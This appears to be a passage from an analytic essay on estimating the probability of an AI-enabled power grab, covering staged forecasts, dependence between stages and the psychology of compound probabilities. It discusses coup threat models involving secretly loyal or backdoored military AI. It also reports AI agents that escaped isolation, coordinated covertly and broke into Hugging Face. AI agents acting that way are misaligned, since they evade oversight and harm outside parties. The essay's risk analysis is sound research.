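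The stages of a power grab might also share causes, and rapid AI progress is the most obvious candidate. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI systems took over most of the work of improving AI and compressed years of progress into months or less. This would make the first stage, AI that outperforms top experts, more likely by any given date. It would also turn a lead of a few months over rivals into an enormous gap in ability, making it more likely that only one small group has the best systems. An attempt would then be more likely to succeed, because Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else, and that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

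So a forecaster who imagines that the first stage has happened should ask how it happened. The later stages may be no more likely than they look today if people built such AI over decades, but all of them are probably more likely if people built it in a year. This is easy to miss because the first stage has happened either way.

Some evidence suggests that the fast version is possible. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's own figures for the share of its AI research and development that AI systems do by themselves, with people supervising only at a high level. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Chan and colleagues also cite estimates of what researchers call returns to research effort. If this number is above 1, fully automated research would speed itself up, and if it is below 1, progress would fade. The central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2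 and 1.9. If the number stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

The acceleration may not happen. The estimates rest on limited data, and nobody knows whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop it. Even if it did happen, its link to the later stages might be weaker than I have suggested, because capabilities could spread quickly to other companies and countries, and AI might also help with safety research and oversight. Chan and colleagues raise all of these possibilities themselves. They are a reason to put the favourable world's probabilities below 0.8, but not to assume that the stages are independent.

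Weak oversight is another possible shared cause, because it raises the probability of three stages. If nobody is watching how a company uses its own AI systems, an insider could more easily gain sole control of them or give them secret loyalties. The insider would also run less risk by trying to seize power, and the people who might have stopped the attempt would hear about it later.

Companies use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them, so, as Chan and colleagues point out, a lot of research could be automated without outsiders knowing. Oversight inside the companies can also be poor. In July 2026, for example, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation on hacking tests coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person was using those agents to gain power, so the incident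 is only indirect evidence about power grabs. But it suggests that even a leading developer can lose track of what its systems are doing, and a conspirator inside the company would benefit from the same weakness.

A leader's ambition links the stages in a different way. Someone who wants power will work hard to get sole control of the best AI and will be more inclined to use it once they have it, so the people who end up in control aren't a random sample of leaders. Suppose one leader in ten would seize power if given the chance, and that such people are five times as likely as others to end up in sole control (these numbers are also invented). Among leaders who do have sole control, about 36% would then seize power. A forecaster who asked about leaders in general would have estimated 10%. Passing the second stage is evidence about the leader's character, just as a success in the two-world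 example is evidence about the world.

This cause probably has little effect on the first stage, since many people are trying to build powerful AI for ordinary reasons. Shared causes can affect some stages more than others, so a forecaster has to consider which stages each cause affects.

A forecaster can account for a shared cause, such as fast progress, by first estimating how likely it is. The forecaster then estimates the stages assuming it happens and again assuming it doesn't, and averages the two results, weighted by how likely each case is. That is how we got 12.4%. This is easier than guessing how surprised you would be after three successes, because you only have to picture two cases, but you do need to know what the shared cause is.

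### Routes that aren't on the list

So far every power grab in the example has gone through all four stages. If some skip a stage, multiplying the stage probabilities gives too low an estimate even when each probability is correct, because the product covers only the futures in which all four stages happen.

Say that in the futures where the four stages don't all happen, someone still manages an AI-enabled power grab 5% of the time by another route. The total is then

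0.124 + 0.876 × 0.05 = 0.168

The omitted route adds about four percentage points, raising the estimate by roughly a third. The 5% applies only to futures the product leaves out, so nothing is counted twice.

The same adjustment more than triples the estimate of the forecaster who multiplied as if the stages were independent. She adds 5% of the remaining 97.9% to her 2.1% and gets 7.0%. Omitted routes matter most when the listed route looks very unlikely. Someone whose staged estimate is one in a thousand should probably spend less time refining the stages and more time looking for other routes, since even a 1% chance of another route would be ten times the whole estimate.

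Candidates for a nomination all go through much the same process, but a power grab could begin in a laboratory, the military or a president's office. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways someone could take over the AI systems that run an automated military, including political subversion, backdoors (hidden ways into a system), instructions planted by insiders, and cyber-attacks from abroad. A list of stages written with a company's chief executive in mind would miss the foreign government. It might also miss that a cyber-attack on an automated army may let the attacker command it rather than just disable it.

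Whether an estimate is missing a route also depends on what is being estimated. The same report describes how countries or companies at the technological frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited. That could happen without anyone overthrowing a government, so a forecaster can leave it out of an estimate of coup risk but not out of an estimate of the risk of extreme power concentration.

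Treating optional steps as required causes the same problem. If one of our four stages turned out to be unnecessary, the true probability would be 15.9% instead of 12.4%. If a group needed only three of the four stages, no matter which three, it would be 26.5%, more than double. The upper limit changes too. Salako's formulas also cover outcomes that need only some of the listed events, and for at least three stages out of four at 0.38 each the limit is 51%, which is higher than the probability of any single stage.

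Plausible lists of steps for a power grab may include steps that demand more than the outcome requires. The coup model starts with AI that outperforms top experts in all the relevant skills. But AI systems could become superhuman in a narrow field such as hacking long before they are superhuman in general, as Chan and colleagues note, and hacking alone might be enough to take over an automated army. Requiring the full set of skills would then make the probability of the first stage too low.

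The obvious fix is to loosen the step to "AI good enough for whatever method the group uses". That makes the step more likely, but the forecaster then has to revisit the later ones. An attempt with weaker AI is less likely to succeed, so she should lower the conditional probability of success. The total will then rise by less than the change to the first step suggests. If she forgets this adjustment, her estimate may be too high.

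## How can a staged estimate come out too high?

A staged estimate can come out too high if the forecaster loosens the definition of an earlier stage but forgets to lower the probability of a later one. A more common cause is probably that the forecaster works everything out correctly and someone then quotes the wrong number.

### A conditional figure quoted as the risk

In the invented example with four stages and two kinds of world, the overall chance of a power grab was 12.4%, and the chance that the first two stages would both happen was 22%. Dividing 12.4 by 22 gives a 56% chance that the last two stages will happen if the first two do. The 56% applies only once a small group controls AI that outperforms top experts. Someone who forgets that condition and uses 56% before knowing whether it will be met overstates the risk by a factor of four and a half.

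If the outcome can't happen without the condition, leaving it out multiplies the estimate by one divided by the condition's probability, which here is 1/0.22, or about 4.5. Dropping a condition that is 95% likely raises the estimate by only about 5%, while dropping one that is 5% likely makes it twenty times too high.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, says in Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, that he thought there was about a 50% chance that we would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that we would stay in charge of our future if we did. This implies a 20% risk of losing control if such AI is created, and a 10% risk overall. Quoting the 20% as the overall risk doubles his estimate. Multiplying the 10% by the chance that such AI arrives makes the estimate too low, because the 10% already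 includes that chance.

Sometimes an estimate is conditional on something other than a stage. AI researchers often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. In an online discussion, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, people considered the narrower question of how likely catastrophe is if we build superintelligence soon with present techniques. One commenter objected that developers will be using different techniques by the time they build it, so the answer could be far higher than the actual risk. The commenter also expected listeners to keep mistaking the answer for a forecast of what will happen.

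To calculate the overall risk from such a figure, we also need the risk when the condition is false. Suppose the risk is 50% with present techniques and 10% with better ones, and there is a 20% chance that developers stick with present techniques (all three numbers are invented). The overall risk is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 18%.

Once a condition has been met, the probability conditional on it becomes the ordinary probability. In March 2016, the prediction markets' 74% for Trump was his overall chance of winning, because he had already got through the first four stages. Davidson told AXRP that he thinks the rulers of China and Russia have already taken half or more of the steps towards an AI-enabled executive coup, because they start with so much power. A high probability for the remaining steps is therefore close to the total risk in those countries, but applying it to the United States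 would assume that the early steps have happened there too.

### Taking one success as proof

A forecaster can also raise the probabilities of the later stages too much. Suppose she correctly gives the first stage 0.38, imagines that it has happened, and concludes that the world must be the kind that favours concentration of power. She then gives each of the other three stages 0.8. Her estimate is 0.38 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 19.5%, but the true figure is 12.4%.

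The first stage happens in 38 of 100 equally likely futures. The world is favourable in 24 of those and unfavourable in the other 14, which she has left out. Statisticians call this the base rate fallacy, and a statistics lecture, *Common mistakes in conditional logic*, describes it as "conditioning too hard". The error is larger when the favourable world is rare. If its starting probability were 5% instead of 30%, the true chance of all four stages would be 2.2%, but a forecaster who took the first success as proof that the world was favourable would estimate 11.8%.

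Unlike updating too little, this mistake doesn't get much worse as the number of stages grows. With eight stages she would say 8.0% when the truth is 5.0%, which is still too high by a factor of about 1.6. The forecaster who moved only halfway was too low by a factor of seven. Most of her later numbers are nearly right, because a careful forecaster would also be almost sure of being in the favourable world after several successes.

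That assumes she stops at 0.8. If she found the story so convincing that she gave each later stage 95%, she would end up at 33%. This could easily happen, since psychologists have found that imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely.

She could also overestimate the evidence a success provides. In the example, each success multiplies the odds of the favourable world by four because each stage is four times as likely to succeed there. Real evidence may be much weaker. Many people are trying to build AI that outperforms experts, and they might well succeed whether or not governments are ready to supervise it. If success were only 1.1 times as likely in the favourable world, one success would raise that world's probability from 30% to 32%, and she should hardly change her estimates for the later stages.

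### When a step provokes resistance

The stages in the two-world example tend to occur together. Some stages of a power grab could instead make others less likely, because other people would see them and react.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. In 40 of them, the chief executive of an AI company openly takes personal control of its best systems. In 40 of them, Congress and the courts are too slow or too divided to restrain AI companies. If these two events were independent, both would happen in 16 futures. But an open bid for control would probably alarm Congress, so suppose the authorities fail to act in only 8 of the 40 futures where the executive makes his bid, and in 32 of the other 60. They still fail to act in 40 futures altogether, so a forecaster who gives each event a 40% chance is right about both. But if she multiplies the two, she gets a 16% chance that both happen,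 twice the true figure of 8%.

The conditional probability of the second event here is 20%. If an open bid always provoked an effective response, that probability would be zero, and so would the chance of both events.

Davidson considered a version of this worry in August 2025, when he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%. He called the figure "very made up" and explained it partly by supposing two difficult steps, each with about a 40% chance of happening. In one step, a company leader would have to do something egregious, such as building secret loyalties into an AI system. Davidson thought the leader might not go that far, or that the world might have recognized the danger and put checks in place by the time it was possible. He seems to have already allowed for resistance in the 40%, so reducing it again for that reason would make the estimate too low. A forecaster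 who assumes that nobody is paying attention at either step would still need to lower the estimate.

The correction should be larger when outsiders can see what is happening. People won't react to a secret loyalty until somebody discovers it, so resistance matters more when a head of state openly fills the army with obedient machines. A failed AI-enabled coup in another country could also provoke resistance.

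Not every defence creates negative dependence, though. Davidson expects military officials to look for hidden loyalties because they already worry about Chinese attempts to seize control of their systems. They would do that whether or not an American company was plotting anything, so a forecaster should lower the probability of success from the start to account for these checks.

Fear of misaligned AI could also link the stages. Davidson says someone planning a coup would want to spread their AI quickly, because it would be much less clear that they could succeed if half the military ran on another company's systems. But a company that has just built superhuman AI might be afraid to give it to the army. Building the technology would then make its military use less likely, at least for a while. Davidson usually assumes that companies won't be worried enough to hold back, and if he's right,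 this link is weak.

Positive and negative dependence can occur in the same forecast. Suppose that in both kinds of world, people notice when a small group gains control of the best AI, and their resistance halves the chance of each of the last two stages. The true probability in the two-world example then falls from 12.4% to 3.1%. A forecaster who accounts for shared causes but not for resistance would still estimate 12.4%, four times the true probability.

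### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

People call a risk "disjunctive" when any one of several routes would be enough to bring it about. The probabilities of these routes combine by "or" instead of "and", so the total is at least as large as the probability of any single route, as *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out. An estimate that covers only one route may therefore be too low. But treating a risk as disjunctive also makes it easy to overestimate, a mistake that some people call a reverse multiple-stage fallacy.

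This is the same kind of mistake as in the example where 24 sub-claims turned 90% into 29%, but it pushes the estimate up instead of down. Suppose there are twenty mutually exclusive routes to an outcome, each with a true probability of 0.5%, for a total of 10%. Someone asked about each route in turn might think 0.5% is absurdly precise and say 2%, which sounds just as cautious. Their twenty answers would add up to 40%.

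Hardly anyone writes out such a sum, because the list of routes could go on forever. More often people say that "the case is disjunctive" and leave the listener to assume that many possibilities add up to a large probability. This argument is harder to check than a flawed product of stage probabilities, because nobody has stated the numbers. But if there really are twenty routes at 2% each, 40% is correct, and a critic who disagrees has to say which routes are less likely than claimed.

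Multiplying can also produce a high risk estimate when the stages are things that have to go right. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, argues this way that AI ruin is likely. Suppose avoiding a power grab requires five safeguards to hold, each with an 80% chance. Multiplying gives a 33% chance of safety and so a 67% risk. But safeguards can share causes, just as the steps of a coup can. Suppose there is a 75% chance of a competent government, and each safeguard holds 95% of the time under a competent government and 35% of the time otherwise. Each safeguard still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold rises to 58%, and the risk falls to 42%. The risk would be far smaller if any one safeguard could stop a coup, so the assumption that safety needs all five also deserves checking.

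### Counting the same coup twice

Even if the probability of every route is right, adding them up can give too high a total. Davidson wondered aloud whether his 10% should be higher, because a company might stage the coup or the executive might, and perhaps he should add the two routes together. If each route had a 10% chance, the total could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, depending on how the routes are related:

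| How the two routes are related | Chance that at least one happens |
|---|---|
| They happen in exactly the same futures | 10% |
| Both need a technology that is 20% likely to exist, and are otherwise unrelated | 15% |
| They are independent | 19% |
| They never happen together | 20% |

In the second row, each route has a 10% chance overall and needs a technology that is only 20% likely, so each has a 50% chance once the technology exists. The chance that at least one of the two then happens is 75%, so the total is 75% of 20%, or 15%. Adding more routes that need the same technology can never raise the total above 20%.

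The company route and the executive route may overlap, depending on how the forecaster defines them. If a president and a chief executive plot together, a forecaster who counts that coup under both headings has counted it twice. If they are rivals, at most one of them ends up in charge. Adding the two 10% estimates is then correct if each is the chance that one rival takes power and the other doesn't, but not if each is the chance that a rival would take power if the other weren't trying. In the second case, if both would have succeeded in 4 futures out of 100, the total is 16% rather than 20%.

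Some factors also make both routes more likely. Sole access to the best AI, according to Forethought, would help both a head of state and a chief executive. That tends to make the two routes occur in the same futures, which brings the total down from 20%. But if a president who tightens his grip on the AI companies makes a company coup less likely, the two routes coincide less often and the total moves back towards the sum. Negative dependence between routes therefore raises the true probability, although negative dependence between stages lowers it.

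Engineers have dealt with this problem for decades by drawing fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. They then find each smallest set of failures that would be enough to cause the accident, and treat each set as a route to it. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)* that these sets usually aren't independent, because one failure can belong to several of them, as when a pump feeds two cooling systems.

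PTC's software manual *Application Example for FTA Calculation Methods* gives an example in which three routes have probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.06. Adding them gives 0.21, treating them as independent gives 0.1963, and the exact answer is 0.1855. Adding therefore overstates the probability by about 13%, and assuming independence by about 6%. Engineers often accept such errors because a slightly too pessimistic safety calculation does little harm.

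Double counting is a bigger problem in forecasts of power grabs than in analyses of very unlikely failures. According to EPRI's *CSA Tutorial* (2026), a training course from an American research institute for the power industry, double counting is very small when failure probabilities are below 0.1%, but can be significant when events with probabilities above 10% appear in many routes to failure. Nearly every route to an AI-enabled coup includes the development of very powerful AI, and most forecasters who worry about coups put the probability of that far above 10%.

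The simplest remedy is to estimate the chance of the shared requirement once, then estimate the chance that at least one route works if the requirement is met. A forecaster who still wants to add routes can add the chance of the first to the chance that the second happens and the first doesn't. For two independent routes at 10% each, that is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or the 19% in the table.

### A stage that already contains the outcome

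The last conditional probability in a list may be close to one only because of how the stages are worded, and a reader may mistake this for a sign that the earlier stages lead almost inevitably to disaster. For example, a forecaster might replace the third stage of the coup model, "the group tries to seize power", with "the group gains decisive control of the state". The last stage, "the attempt succeeds", would then be almost certain because it says nearly the same thing.

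The chain rule still works with this list, but the probability of the third stage must now also reflect the difficulty of the old fourth stage. In the two-world example, the correct probability for the new third stage is 0.72 × 0.78, or 56%. A forecaster who changes the wording but keeps 0.72 has in effect deleted the last stage, which raises her estimate from 12.4% to 15.9%.

"A small group controls the AI" has the same problem. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised systems, rather than one general AI model, to run all the robots and drones. A group whose general model was secretly loyal would still have to get that loyalty into all of those systems, past contractors who might use people or less powerful AI to review the designs. He thinks it might be very hard to predict whether this would work. The phrase could therefore mean controlling a company's best model, which is relatively likely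 but leaves a great deal to do, or controlling the systems that run the armed forces, which is much less likely but leaves almost nothing to do. The estimate comes out too high if the forecaster uses the first meaning when she judges how likely control is and the second when she judges what follows.

To check for this, she can try to describe a plausible future in which every stage before the last has happened but the outcome hasn't. If she can't, either the last stage is a formality, like a party convention for a candidate who already has a majority of the delegates, or an earlier stage already includes the outcome. In the second case, she should reconsider the probability she gave that earlier stage.

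### When a conditional estimate is the right one

None of this makes conditional estimates inferior. For some purposes, the overall risk is the wrong number.

One such purpose is planning for a situation that may arise. A government deciding what to do if a single company gets far ahead should use the risk in that situation, even if it is unlikely to arise. Engineers do this routinely. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) defines Risk Achievement Worth as the increase in the probability of an accident when the probability of a particular failure is set to 1. The failures that raise the risk most should come first in contingency plans. Risk Reduction Worth is the decrease when that probability is set to 0, the most that preventing the failure could achieve.

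Conditional estimates are also the natural way to compare policies. Davidson thinks the risk would probably be lower than it is now if the United States built advanced AI in a single government project designed very carefully to prevent coups, because the companies currently face so few constraints. He thinks several regulated projects would be safer still. Each of these three probabilities is conditional on a different policy, and his ranking of them could be right even if his overall estimate of 10% is badly wrong. A commenter in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* also considers the risk separately for different cases, such as the leading AI company having a three-year lead.

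Comparing policies requires distinguishing between learning that a stage has happened and making it happen. In the two-world example, learning that people have developed AI that outperforms top experts raises the chance of a power grab from 12.4% to 33%, partly because the news is evidence that the world favours concentration of power. If a government could instead make the first stage certain by paying for a crash programme, whatever kind of world it was in, the programme's success would not be evidence about the world, and the chance of a power grab would rise only to 15.9%. Someone who used the 33% to argue against the programme would exaggerate the danger it adds by a factor of about six. NASA's measures avoid this error by holding the other probabilities constant when the analyst changes one. That suits a question about what to do, but it would give too low an answer to someone who wants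 to know how much to raise their estimate if they learn that the technology has arrived.

A conditional figure is much harder to misuse if the condition is in the same sentence and the probability of the condition is given with it. For the two-world example, with a deadline added, a good label would be "We think there is a 22% chance that by 2045 a small group will control AI that outperforms top experts. If that happens, we think there is a 56% chance that the group will seize power, which makes the overall chance about 12%."

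## How well do people judge the probability of linked events?

There is no record of AI-enabled coups to count, so the probabilities in a staged estimate come from judgment. Psychologists have tested this kind of judgment since the 1950s, mostly by asking students about marbles, cards and imaginary people. Two of their findings seem to conflict. People usually overestimate the probability of a chain of events when they judge it as a whole, which suggests that forecasts of complicated events are too high. But when people suppose that one event has happened, they often adjust their estimate of the next too little, and a forecaster who does this at every stage gets a combined probability that is too low.

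### Judging a chain as a whole

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973), people chose between bets like these two. In the first, half the marbles in a bag are red, and you win by drawing a red one. In the second, 90% are red, but you have to draw a red one seven times in a row, putting it back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, slightly less than the first bet's 50%.

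Most people also preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag where 10% were red, which had a 52% chance of winning. So they overestimated the chance of succeeding on every draw and underestimated the chance of succeeding at least once. The bets in each choice differed by only two percentage points, so the choices show the direction of the mistake but not its size.

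In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) explain both choices by anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. In the marble bets, the number at hand is the chance of a single draw. People start at 90% and don't come down far enough, or start at 10% and don't go up far enough.

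People also seem to be bad at multiplying in their heads. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of high-school students to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 in five seconds, and another group to estimate the same product written in descending order. The median guesses were 512 and 2,250, and the right answer is 40,320.

Not everyone makes this mistake with bets. In an experiment by Aydogan and Bleichrodt (2016), 60% of the participants correctly treated multi-step gambles as equivalent to simple ones with the same overall probabilities. The rest found the multi-step gambles more attractive. Practice doesn't seem to help much. In *Verbal and Behavioral Learning in a Probability Compounding Task* (2003), people chose between simple and multi-step lotteries after some practice, with more or less information about how compound probabilities work. The extra information changed what they said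 about the lotteries, but not which ones they chose.

Tversky and Kahneman thought this would make people too optimistic about plans, which need a series of steps to succeed, and too relaxed about complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail in many ways. An AI-enabled power grab resembles both. Each plot needs several steps to succeed, so an outsider who considers one in detail will probably overestimate its chances. But a power grab could happen by several routes, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of them works. We therefore can't infer from the experiments whether a direct estimate of the whole risk will be too high or too low.

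### When a longer story seems likelier

Anchoring can make a chain of events seem more likely than it is. People sometimes even rate a chain as more likely than one of its links, which is the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described an imaginary woman called Linda, who is outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% of the students chose the second. It can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

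Their explanation is that people judge how well the description fits Linda instead of how likely it is, and adding feminism improves the fit. Experts do this too. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians short case histories, such as that of a woman with a blood clot in her lungs, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. On average, 91% ranked a typical symptom combined with an unusual one above the unusual one alone. For the woman with the clot, this meant ranking shortness of breath together with partial paralysis above partial paralysis.

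The study closest to the subject of power grabs took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Tversky and Kahneman asked some of their 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the others how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would also be suspended. The geometric mean of the answers was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, over three times as high.

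No forecaster contradicted themselves, since each answered only one question. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. The second group's answer may have been too high because the invasion story was so persuasive, or the first group's may have been too low because they didn't think of Poland as a possible cause. Both probably happened, but citing the study only as proof that detailed scenarios inflate estimates leaves out the second possibility.

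Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a scenario might inflate probability estimates because it is easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. Forecasters could easily see that the United States and the Soviet Union would be likely to break off relations if Russia invaded Poland, but they were supposed to estimate the much lower probability that both would happen. They could know the difference and still start from the conditional probability. This is the same mistake as quoting a conditional figure as the overall risk, but it occurs in one person's own reasoning.

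The causal link seems to matter. In another problem, 58% of 115 students mistakenly thought it more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, only 29% of a second group made the same mistake. People are therefore most likely to overestimate the probability of a chain of events when they judge it as a whole and each step leads naturally to the next, as in most accounts of an AI-enabled coup.

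### Is it really a mistake?

Misreading seems to explain only some of these errors. Next to the other option, "Linda is a bank teller" can sound as if it means a bank teller who isn't a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman changed it to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the error became less common, but 57% of the students still rated it as less probable than Linda being a feminist bank teller. They also asked 62 of the physicians whether they had taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one, and 60 said they hadn't.

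People may also not use the word "probable" as mathematicians do. So Tversky and Kahneman left the word out and asked people to bet on the rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with a green added at the start, which looks more typical of a mostly green die but can't come up unless the shorter one does. With $25 at stake, 65% of 125 students chose the longer sequence. Later experimenters who combined bets with unambiguous wording found the conjunction fallacy just as often as with ordinary questions.

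The strongest objection is that the mistake depends on how the question is asked. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had heart attacks, 65% gave a higher figure for the second. When they asked instead how many men out of 100, 25% made the mistake. When they also asked how many of the 100 were over 55, 11% did, in a group of 360. This suggests that counting imaginary futures, as in the 100 equally likely futures used earlier to explain overlap, is a better way to judge a chain of events than asking how probable it feels.

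Training also helps when the comparison is easy to see. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% rated the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller, against 82% of undergraduates who answered on the same scale. But when the two statements were among eight to be ranked, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made the same error. A forecaster reading a scenario about an AI company seizing power usually has no shorter version beside it for comparison, so her statistics courses may not help her much.

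Tversky and Kahneman say they built their problems to produce the error, so 85% isn't an estimate of how often people make it in ordinary life. The effect also varies with the story, and at least one replication, using a character called James, found no effect. Psychologists are still studying the cause, and Marshall and Meins (2025), in *Probability errors in adults’ and children’s decision-making*, ran three more studies of the 1983 explanation.

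### Supposing and learning

Unlike the direct estimates discussed so far, a staged estimate needs conditional probabilities. Yudkowsky thinks people get these wrong because they update less on imagined surprises than on real ones. The best test of this is *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012), which compared people who supposed something with people who learned it.

Two of the three experiments used decks of 20 cards, each showing an animal (a dog or a duck) and a coloured square (green or yellow). One deck had nine green dogs, two green ducks, one yellow dog and eight yellow ducks. Half of its cards show dogs, but 9 of the 11 green ones do, so someone who knows a card is green should put the chance that it shows a dog at 82%. Participants saw the cards too quickly to count them, then drew one face down. In the "learn" group, the experimenter uncovered half the card and asked about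 the other half. In the "suppose" group, the experimenter uncovered nothing and asked, for example, how likely the card was to show a dog supposing that it was green.

The learners were more accurate than the supposers, though their answers should have been equally good. In the first experiment, the learners' estimates were off by an average of 9 percentage points and the supposers' by 16. In the second, the averages were 13 and 21. Each experiment had 40 Princeton undergraduates, in 20 pairs who answered matching questions. In both experiments, the learner was more accurate in 16 of the 20 pairs.

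However, these two experiments don't show that supposing makes people too timid. The two groups' average answers were almost the same, and in the first experiment the supposers' estimates were further from 50% than the learners'. The supposers were less accurate, but their errors wouldn't always make a staged estimate too low.

The third experiment, on politics, found a difference in direction. Zhao and colleagues asked 60 undergraduates about the 1992 presidential election, which most of them would have been too young to remember. In the learn group, the experimenter looked up the result in one swing state on a website while the participant watched, then asked how likely Bill Clinton was to have had the same result in another. The suppose group answered the same question assuming he had won (or lost) the first state. A control group was told nothing about any other state.

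| Group | Average probability given | Penalty for inaccuracy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the result in another state | 64% | 0.18 |
| Supposed the result in another state | 53% | 0.25 |
| Heard about no other state | 51% | 0.29 |

The supposers answered almost as if they had heard nothing. Clinton had the same result in both states in 60% of the pairs, so the learners' average was slightly too high and the supposers' was too low. The penalty in the last column is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

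If we take the learners as the standard, the supposers moved only about 15% of the way, from 51% to 53%, while the learners reached 64%. In the invented example with two kinds of world, the true chance of all four stages was 12.4%. A forecaster who didn't condition at all would put it at 2.1%, and one who moved 15% of the way from each stage's separate probability to its conditional probability would put it at 3.0%. On these numbers, the assumption that a forecaster moves halfway overestimated how much people adjust.

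That calculation relies heavily on groups of only 20 students. The difference between the supposers and the control group was small enough that it could be chance, so the supposers may not have moved at all, or may have moved somewhat further than 15%. The learners also had extra information, which probably explains some of their advantage. Each answered five questions and so saw up to five real results, and knowing that Clinton had won four other states should raise anyone's estimate for the fifth. Even so, a forecaster estimating stage four of a power grab has the same disadvantage as the supposers, because she has seen none of the earlier stages happen.

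Zhao and colleagues suggest that we may lack the imagination to simulate believing something. They ask whether readers could say in advance what else they would believe if they thought lions were roaming their neighborhood. This explanation fits the evidence, but the students might instead have put less effort into a question about an event they had no reason to think was real.

In earlier work on briefly shown pictures, some of the same researchers found that people's direct estimates of a conditional probability were closer to the truth than values calculated by dividing their estimates of P(A and B) by their estimates of P(B). If that carries over to staged estimates, people who make them are at least right to ask how likely each stage is if the earlier ones have happened.

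### Caution with evidence

People can also update too little when the evidence is in front of them. In the 1960s, Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards asked people to work out which of several bags an experimenter was drawing poker chips from. In a well-known version of the problem, 70% of the chips in one bag are red and 30% are blue, and the other bag has the opposite mix. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people think the chance that it is the mostly red bag is about 70% or 80%. It is 97%, because each of the four extra reds multiplies the odds by 7/3.

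Guessing which bag the chips come from is like guessing which kind of world we live in from the stages that have succeeded. In the two-world example, each success should multiply the odds of the favourable world by four. If a forecaster only doubled the odds each time, she would put the overall chance at 7.0% instead of 12.4%.

People may understand the evidence well enough but hesitate to give an extreme number. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, attributes their caution to the way they report their opinions. That would support Yudkowsky's complaint that people avoid probabilities near 0 and 1. The cause hardly matters for a staged estimate, because it is calculated by multiplying the probabilities that forecasters report.

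People's probability estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to name values that various quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, had only a 10% chance of falling below or exceeding. They then gave those values to a second group and asked for the odds. The second group should have said about 9 to 1, but their median answer was 3 to 1, perhaps because even odds are a natural place to start. Their estimates were too cautious, as events they gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time, while the first group was overconfident, as events it put at 10% happened 24% of the time. Questions about the stages of a power grab usually ask for a probability directly, as the second group's did, so we should expect the answers to lean towards 50%.

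People sometimes update too much instead. Tversky and Kahneman also report that people tend to predict whichever outcome best matches a description and largely ignore how common that outcome is. Someone who takes one success as proof that the world favours concentration of power makes this mistake. People seem to update too little when the evidence is a series of small, similar pieces, like poker chips, and too much when it is a single vivid one. A forecaster could picture the stages of a power grab either way, and so could err in either direction.

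### Causes and clues

Forecasters may also give a cause more weight as evidence than an equally informative effect. Tversky and Kahneman (1980) asked people whether a daughter is more likely to have blue eyes if her mother does, or a mother if her daughter does. The two probabilities are equal if blue eyes are equally common in both generations. But most people who thought they differed chose the first as more likely, because a mother's eyes help to cause her daughter's, and it feels more natural to reason from cause to effect than from effect to cause.

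They returned to this in 1983, noting that people may judge one political event more probable than another and yet give conditional probabilities that make this impossible. By the chain rule,

P(A | B) / P(B | A) = P(A) / P(B)

so if A is more probable than B, A given B must also be more probable than B given A. Someone who thinks a strong causal link runs from A to B can easily get this backwards.

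This is a serious problem for staged estimates, because much of the dependence between stages comes from clues, and in the two-world example all of it does. A forecaster who imagines one company having sole control of the best AI will probably think of the advantages this gives the plotters. She is less likely to ask what allowed the company to gain that control, such as weak regulators or rivals that had fallen far behind, even though these conditions would also make the next stage more likely.

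### What the list does to the numbers

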